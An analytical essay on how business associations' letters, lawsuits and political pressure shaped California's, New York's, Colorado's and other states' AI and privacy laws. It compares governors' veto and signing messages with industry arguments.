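The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes the changes to "public comments and further consideration". An agency has to write something of this kind, though, and the phrase does not show how much the comments mattered compared with everything else that happened that spring.

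The threat of lawsuits is a rival explanation. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who led the campaign for the 2020 ballot measure that created the agency, warned in April that it would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the earlier version. His warning suggests that litigation worried at least one member who had no reason to favor the industry. The comments may still have contributed, because a plaintiff could have raised CalChamber's objection about legal authority in court.

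Pressure from elected officials is another possible explanation. State lawmakers had criticized the drafts, and LAist reported that Governor Newsom told the agency in a letter that the rules overstepped its authority and that he supported the rollback. His letter came in late April, after the board had cut the rule back, so it cannot have caused that decision, though the board may have known his views. The letter could have helped settle the May vote. Newsom agreed with the business groups' legal argument, which suggests that comments can also work by giving politicians arguments to use.

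The board may also have been persuaded that the draft would cost businesses too much. The agency said it had narrowed the rules to simplify them and reduce costs to business, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*. The advocacy group disputes the claim about legal authority, noting that the ballot measure told the agency to regulate consumers' access and opt-out rights over automated decisions. That is a good argument for the agency's authority over opt-out rules, but it is less relevant to limits on AI training.

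Opponents of the rollback had far less success. Nearly 30 unions and privacy and digital rights groups wrote to the agency in April urging it to keep regulating AI, but the board did not restore what it had cut.

The final round of comments is the best evidence that comments alone were not enough to change the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board received hundreds, according to the IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*, and made no further significant changes. Some commenters argued that the narrower definition was still too broad, and others that deleting "artificial intelligence" had created a loophole. The agency told both groups it disagreed. But by then the business groups had won most of what they wanted, so the board had less reason to give them more.

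## How governors and legislators have responded

California's privacy agency had to answer the objections it received, but a governor can ignore a veto request letter. Governors usually publish their reasons for a veto and sometimes for a signature, so readers can compare those reasons with the letters. The table lists ten state bills that associations asked governors to reject, in the order the governors decided. It leaves out New York's S 9051 because CCIA sent its comments to a committee, not to Governor Kathy Hochul.

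| Bill | Associations' request | Governor's decision | Reason the governor gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Veto (US Chamber, Chamber of Progress, CTA) | Polis signed it in May 2024; legislators delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 | He supported its aim but asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect |
| California SB 1047 | Veto (at least four letters) | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | It judged models by size instead of risk and lacked a basis in evidence |
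| Virginia HB 2094 | Veto (US Chamber) | Youngkin vetoed it in 2025 | Existing laws protect consumers, and the bill would burden startups |
| California SB 53 | Veto unless changed (CTA) | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | It balances innovation and safety while federal standards are missing |
| California AB 1064 | Veto (CCIA's coalition, NetChoice) | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | It might keep minors from using chatbots at all |
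| New York RAISE Act | Veto (NetChoice) | Hochul signed it in December 2025, once lawmakers agreed to rewrite it | The original lacked "adequate specificity" |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Veto (NetChoice, CCIA) | Lamont signed it in 2026 | – |
| Colorado HB26-1210 | Veto (US Chamber) | Polis vetoed it in June 2026 | It was too broad and would have stopped some discounts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Veto (NetChoice, CCIA) | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 | Congress and the president had failed to act |
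| New York A 3411 | Veto (CCIA) | Hochul vetoed it in November 2026 | – |

The governors vetoed five of these ten bills and signed five, which is a high veto rate. By comparison, Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the bills that California's legislature passed in 2024, according to CalMatters (2025), and Polis vetoed 12 bills in 2026 and signed 436. But associations ask for vetoes of contested bills, and CalMatters notes that Newsom also blocks bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. Ten hand-picked bills cannot show whether a letter raises the odds of a veto. The governors' reasons and the changes that lawmakers made to the surviving bills are somewhat more informative.

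### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Business groups sent Newsom at least four requests to veto SB 1047. The longest came on September 6, 2024, from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, including CCIA and TechNet. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill three weeks later, but in his message to the state senate he agreed with the groups on fewer points than the veto suggests.

Newsom rejected two of the trade associations' arguments. NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other groups had called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical". Newsom wrote that he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people. SIIA (2024) wanted federal efforts to remain the backbone of AI safety policy, and the California Chamber called the risks "global issues warranting federal solutions". Newsom thought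 a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom accepted parts of three of the associations' other arguments. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence, which is close to the "too early" argument, though he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. This resembles the associations' demand to regulate uses instead of models. But the associations also wanted the person who misuses a model, rather than its developer, to answer for the harm, and Newsom never wrote that developers should be spared that responsibility.

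Newsom's veto message does not mention liability, which was the letters' main objection, or their complaints about vague terms. On liability, the California Chamber compared the bill to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. The comparison was unfair, since the final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

Newsom's most distinctive reason for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a reason to regulate more companies, yet the California Chamber had also made the argument in its letter, calling the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because cheaper models could cause critical harms unchecked. Newsom may have taken the point from the letter,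 or he may equally have met it elsewhere, since he described the choice of threshold as key to the whole debate. His staff at least did not copy the letter's count of leading AI companies, because he placed 32 of the world's top 50 in California and the Chamber placed 35 there.

Newsom's later decision casts doubt on how much the size of the models mattered to him. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it and exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and yearly audits, so the burdens that the associations complained about may have mattered more to Newsom than the reason he put first. A more generous explanation is that he wanted evidence, as he had said, and signed a bill that followed it. After the veto he asked a group of experts for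 a report on frontier AI, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that it recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

As an alternative, the California Chamber's coalition wrote that it would support an executive order or a bill "next year", perhaps one that built on federal safety standards. The next year, the California Chamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had all signed the letter, opposed that year's bill, SB 53. They could reply that SB 53 is binding, while they had offered to support something like the White House's voluntary commitments. Still, a governor who vetoes a bill because an association promises to back a better one should get a more detailed promise.

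Associations were far from alone in asking for this veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi and eight members of California's congressional delegation also opposed it. After the veto, Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

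### The vetoes in Virginia, California and Colorado

Virginia's Glenn Youngkin came closest to repeating an association's letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that lawmakers should rely on existing law first and that HB 2094 would hurt small businesses. In his veto message, Youngkin cited the "many laws currently in place" on discrimination, privacy and libel, and small firms that "lack large legal compliance departments". He left out the Chamber's complaint about a patchwork and didn't take up its request for a review of how the bill fitted with Virginia law.

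Youngkin had his own reasons for the veto, so it should not be credited to the Chamber. He had already set out an AI policy in a 2024 executive order, and in his veto message he emphasized the 10,000 startups his administration had helped to launch. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit saw the veto as part of a wider Republican preference for innovation over regulation. Some consumer groups also opposed HB 2094, but because they thought it was too weak, with loopholes that made it "almost meaningless in practice".

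Newsom wrote that he supported the aim of AB 1064, California's chatbot bill, but that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that children could not prepare for a world full of AI if the state kept them from using it. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had been making this case in advertisements, opinion articles and letters. The letter from CCIA (2025) and its partners also predicted that teachers would have fewer suitable AI tools. Reports of Newsom's message mention neither the First Amendment nor the $40 billion in tax revenue that CCIA thought the state might lose.

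Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, in place of AB 1064. It requires companies to warn users who might mistake a companion chatbot for a person, and to have procedures for keeping harmful material from users. CCIA and Chamber of Progress had come to favor SB 243 as the alternative, but TechNet opposed both bills. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, first backed SB 243 but withdrew its support, arguing that negotiators had weakened the bill. Newsom's office had advised on the late amendments. The legislators who wrote the two bills supported each other's work and wanted Newsom to sign both.

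Lilly, writing for NetChoice, asked Newsom in one letter to veto five bills, including AB 1064 and AB 56, which requires warning labels on social media. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed AB 56 in the same week.

Jared Polis's veto of Colorado's HB26-1210 on June 2, 2026 is the most recent for which a governor's reasons are public. The bill would have stopped companies from using personal data, such as browsing history, to set an individual price or wage. Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reported his objections that the bill would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and would punish companies for lowering prices as well as raising them. Three weeks earlier, Richards had told Polis on behalf of the US Chamber that the bill was too broad and threatened targeted discounts.

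The strength of Polis's objection depends on how well the bill's exceptions covered acceptable discounts. Lawmakers had amended the bill to permit loyalty and rewards programs, and EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) argues that it already exempted "a long list of pro-consumer discounts". Polis answered that some acceptable discount might not fit the definitions. That is a weakness of a ban with listed exceptions, because a business has to worry about any discount the drafters failed to think of. Maryland's narrower law bans surveillance pricing in grocery stores only when the shopper ends up paying more, which would have met Polis's main objection.

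The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis also called the bill redundant because he had just signed SB 26-189, the replacement for the state's AI law. Richards, who wrote his letter the day before that signing, had not argued that other Colorado law covered the problem. According to Colorado Politics (2026), Polis said that SB 26-189 would give people more transparency when an automated tool led to an unfair price or wage, and that anti-discrimination law would still apply. Neither protection does what HB26-1210 would have done, because a worker who learns that software has lowered her pay can still be paid less unless the reason is discriminatory.

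The veto was one of twelve that Polis issued after the 2026 session, his highest total in eight years. In at least five of them he sided with the technology industry, according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026). He rejected limits on driverless trucks because he wanted Colorado to be "on the cutting edge of innovation". He thought requiring social media companies to answer warrants within 24 hours was too onerous, and he said a 5% fee on purchases inside video games would disrupt gaming. He also vetoed a bill to stop credit card companies from charging merchants fees on sales tax, saying lawmakers should "facilitate new financial technologies".

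Businesses disagreed about the credit card bill, so "business" is too broad a label for the winning side. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, wanted Polis to sign it, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills* (2026). Polis told an interviewer that he "personally evaluates every bill", and he has been skeptical of business regulation for years. He wrote in one veto letter that government should not tell private companies of any size how to use their revenue. Given that belief, he would not need a trade association to persuade him to oppose a price rule.

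### Which arguments governors accept

The next table compares the letters with the four vetoes whose reasons are public. "Not raised" means the associations did not make the argument in these letters.

| Argument | SB 1047 (Newsom) | HB 2094 (Youngkin) | AB 1064 (Newsom) | HB26-1210 (Polis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and cost | Adopted | Adopted | Partly adopted (lost access to useful tools) | Adopted (lost discounts) |
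| Patchwork | Rejected | Ignored | Not raised | Not raised |
| Constitutional | Not raised | Not raised | No mention reported | Not raised |
| Vagueness | Ignored | Not raised | Adopted as a complaint about breadth | Adopted as a complaint about breadth |
| Too early | Partly adopted | Partly adopted (the technology changes fast) | Not raised | Not raised |
| Existing law | Ignored | Adopted | Not raised | Polis's own point |
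| Wrong target | Partly adopted | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised |

Governors of both parties accept the innovation argument, usually in general terms, and none repeated an association's dollar figure. The decisive complaint against AB 1064 and HB26-1210 was that each bill would cover something harmless, such as a homework helper or a discount. A governor can explain that to voters more easily than a forecast of lost GDP, and can make the complaint without opposing the bill's purpose. Newsom and Polis both wrote that they agreed with the sponsors' goals, much as the associations do in their opening paragraphs.

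The existing-law argument was most successful with Youngkin and Polis, the two governors most doubtful about regulation in general. The constitutional argument does not seem to have helped the associations here, although Polis cited legal risk when he vetoed the video game fee.

Governors have raised the patchwork argument when signing AI bills, but none gave it as a reason in the four vetoes. Polis complained about a patchwork of state rules in his letter on signing SB 24-205, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, asked legislators to keep the law in line with any future federal standard so that businesses would not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". SB 53 already lets a developer report incidents through a federal channel if a suitable one exists. Both governors treated a patchwork as a reason to make state laws match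 rather than to have none. In Connecticut, Ned Lamont signed SB 5 despite CCIA's warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reported.

### How the RAISE Act changed after it passed

An association that loses the vote on a bill can still get much of what it wanted in the final text. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied New York's legislature unsuccessfully against the RAISE Act, then turned to the governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Under an unusual arrangement, New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers pass specific changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year.

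In December 2025, Hochul's office replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. Lawmakers won back some of the original bill before she signed. The table traces the bill through its versions, based on Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

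| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Those with over $500 million in revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
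| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", a version of the vagueness argument that Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in full in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. But most of the changes have little to do with clarity. The ban on releasing dangerous models was arguably vague, since it depended on what risk is "unreasonable", but the $10 million fine and the threshold of $100 million in computing costs were as clear as the $1 million fine and the threshold of $500 million in revenue that replaced them.

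The switch to revenue can exempt a young company that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but hasn't sold much yet. It also exempts foreign developers with low revenue. Hochul's proposal also dropped a provision aimed at companies that train a small model on the output of a large one, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did. Her proposal therefore treated some of the industry's foreign rivals more lightly than the bill that American associations had wanted her to veto.

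The change to incident reports may matter more than the deadline that lawmakers kept. The legislature's bill required developers to report once they had evidence of an increased risk of harm. Under the amended text, according to the San Francisco Public Press, most incidents count only after someone has died or been hurt. The newspaper gives the example of stolen model weights. The original bill would have required the developer to report the theft, but now it must do so only if the theft leads to death or injury. Gounardes, the senate sponsor, had written the original clause to close that gap in California's law.

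These changes match NetChoice's interests, and removing the release ban meets its complaint that the bill would punish developers for what others did, but they do not show that Hochul made them for NetChoice. She adopted text that California's lawmakers and lobbyists had settled on months before. Lapowsky's anonymous sources also said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked. Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's during the negotiations, but it still welcomed the final law.

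Hochul uses chapter amendments on about one in seven of the bills that reach her, MultiState found, more than any governor before her. But she replaced an unusual amount of this act, and the amending bill is more than twice as long as the original.

Lawmakers got more than the first draft of the deal suggested. Besides the 72-hour deadline, they got an office in the state's financial regulator with power to write rules. They also got wording that requires developers to explain in detail how they will handle a risk, whereas Hochul's draft had them explain how they would "approach" it. Bores, the assembly sponsor, said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

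### SB 53 and its late amendments

California's bill had already changed under pressure before New York copied its text. The San Francisco Public Press reports that in the weeks before the final vote in September 2025, legislators cut SB 53's fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections, loosened its reporting rules and removed its outside audits. CTA had written to Newsom in August that it would want him to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged, so the timing is consistent with a response to industry complaints.

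TechNet, the California Chamber and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the amended bill when Newsom signed it. The amendments satisfied some companies. Anthropic, which spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, had endorsed it by then, and a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step". In California, at least, lawmakers seem to have bargained with the companies that would have to comply and accepted that their trade groups would stay opposed. The groups' continued opposition makes some sense, because they also represent members that no frontier law covers yet and that fear the next one.

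### Two years of changes to Colorado's AI law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis on May 7, 2024, to veto Colorado's AI bill, SB 24-205, and Chamber of Progress (2024) did the same three days later. Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He had told reporters that he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect for some time, which left room for changes. A week later, AFSA (2024), a trade group for lenders, and other associations wrote to thank him for the concerns he had expressed, and said lawmakers had not addressed the "overwhelming majority" of the associations' concerns.

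Polis set up a working group to revise the law, but legislators could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. In August he asked them to take up the issue again in a special session. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. One bill would have rewritten the law around disclosure, and another would have repealed it.

A compromise lasted a few days. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's main author, said that consumer groups, teachers, unions and business had all accepted it, but that the technology industry then decided overnight that it would rather keep the 2024 law. He told the senate that this made a solution for everyone impossible, the Kiowa County Press reported. In a Denver7 television report, he said that "big tech didn't like the deal because they don't like the liability". Meghan Pensyl of BSA replied only that the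 proposal "fell short". Legislators moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and left the rest of the law unchanged. Business Law Today argued that this was not a victory for the industry because the law still stood.

On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in xAI's lawsuit barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law. Lawmakers introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14, according to the timeline in McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The new law covers only software that companies use to make important decisions about people. It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and that duty was the core of the original. Polis's office called the replacement "a model", MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026) reported.

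The associations failed to get a veto in 2024 but had most of what they wanted by 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) attributes the change to extensive industry pushback, the governor's working group and xAI's suit. It is hard to say which mattered most. The lawsuit and the approaching start date probably did more at the end than any letter, since two years of lobbying had produced only a delay and the replacement passed within weeks of the court order. But legislators had been trying to rewrite the law for two years, so they were ready to replace it quickly. The original start date also helped the associations, because it allowed Polis to sign a bill he disliked and gave its opponents two more sessions to change it.

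### What legislators say about the pressure

Sponsors of these bills often talk about industry pressure but rarely mention letters. Gounardes complained of advertisements and text messages from well-funded groups that would "parachute into New York", and joked that they had warned of a future without rainbows or ice cream. He told City & State New York that lawmakers had stood up to "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Brianna Titone, a Colorado representative who voted against the delay, said the large technology companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with "Big Tech".

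All of these politicians were explaining a defeat or defending a compromise, so they had reason to describe the other side as rich and unreasonable. Gounardes's account of the negotiations is more useful because it is less flattering to him. He admitted to the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise. He called the deal a pragmatic compromise.

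New York is also the one place where someone has counted the letters. Legislators received 79 about the RAISE Act, of which 73, from safety groups, startups, investors and independent experts, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Hochul then rewrote it despite that support and polls in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. The balance of letters matched the legislature's vote but did not predict the governor's response, though most of the letters may never have reached her because they were addressed to the legislature.

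Before signing SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar laws but had been unwilling because many of them "are captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. He was talking about Washington, although NetChoice and CCIA had just asked him for a veto in Illinois. He offered no evidence for the charge, and two facts complicate it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic also sent representatives to the signing.

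### Why agreement does not prove influence

A governor's reasons may match an association's letter because the letter persuaded the governor, or because the association wrote it to fit the governor's existing views. The California Chamber's letter on SB 1047 quotes Newsom's warning, from a talk in Berkeley earlier that year, about what would happen if California were to "chase a shiny object". The Chamber knew his view and wrote with it in mind, so if he later gave a similar reason for the veto, he may have been repeating what he already thought.

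Governors and legislators face other pressures at the same time as they receive the letters. Companies also lobby in their own names and sometimes threaten to leave the state. A Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter describes California's technology companies telling politicians in 2025 that they would leave unless the politicians backed down from strict AI rules, a tactic that activists believed had worked. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the AB 1064 veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The effect of campaign money is even harder to separate from the effect of the arguments. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, attacked Bores in advertisements while Hochul was deciding on his bill. One person who had seen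 her changes and disliked them told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her".

Hochul also had donors on both sides. Bores, the bill's sponsor, co-hosted a fundraiser in October 2025 that raised nearly $250,000 for her reelection, though her decision was a poor result for his side. She also raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions", a routine denial for a governor's office. Hochul faced federal pressure as well. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the RAISE Act, and a law that matched California's may have looked easier to defend.

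Some evidence would separate these explanations better than comparing letters and messages. If a governor acted against her own earlier views after reading a letter, that would be a good sign of persuasion, but none of the vetoes here clearly fits that description. If lawmakers added a particular sentence that an association had proposed, shared opinions would be a poor explanation for the match. CCIA's coalition told Newsom that it had offered wording to AB 1064's author, and legislators did narrow that bill, but the coalition did not publish the wording with its letter.

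Most of the documents that could settle such questions are not public. New York does not disclose the details of chapter amendment talks. The San Francisco Public Press asked for records of Wiener's contacts with industry from the period when he was revising SB 53, but he did not respond, and officials declined to release them. California's open records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence.
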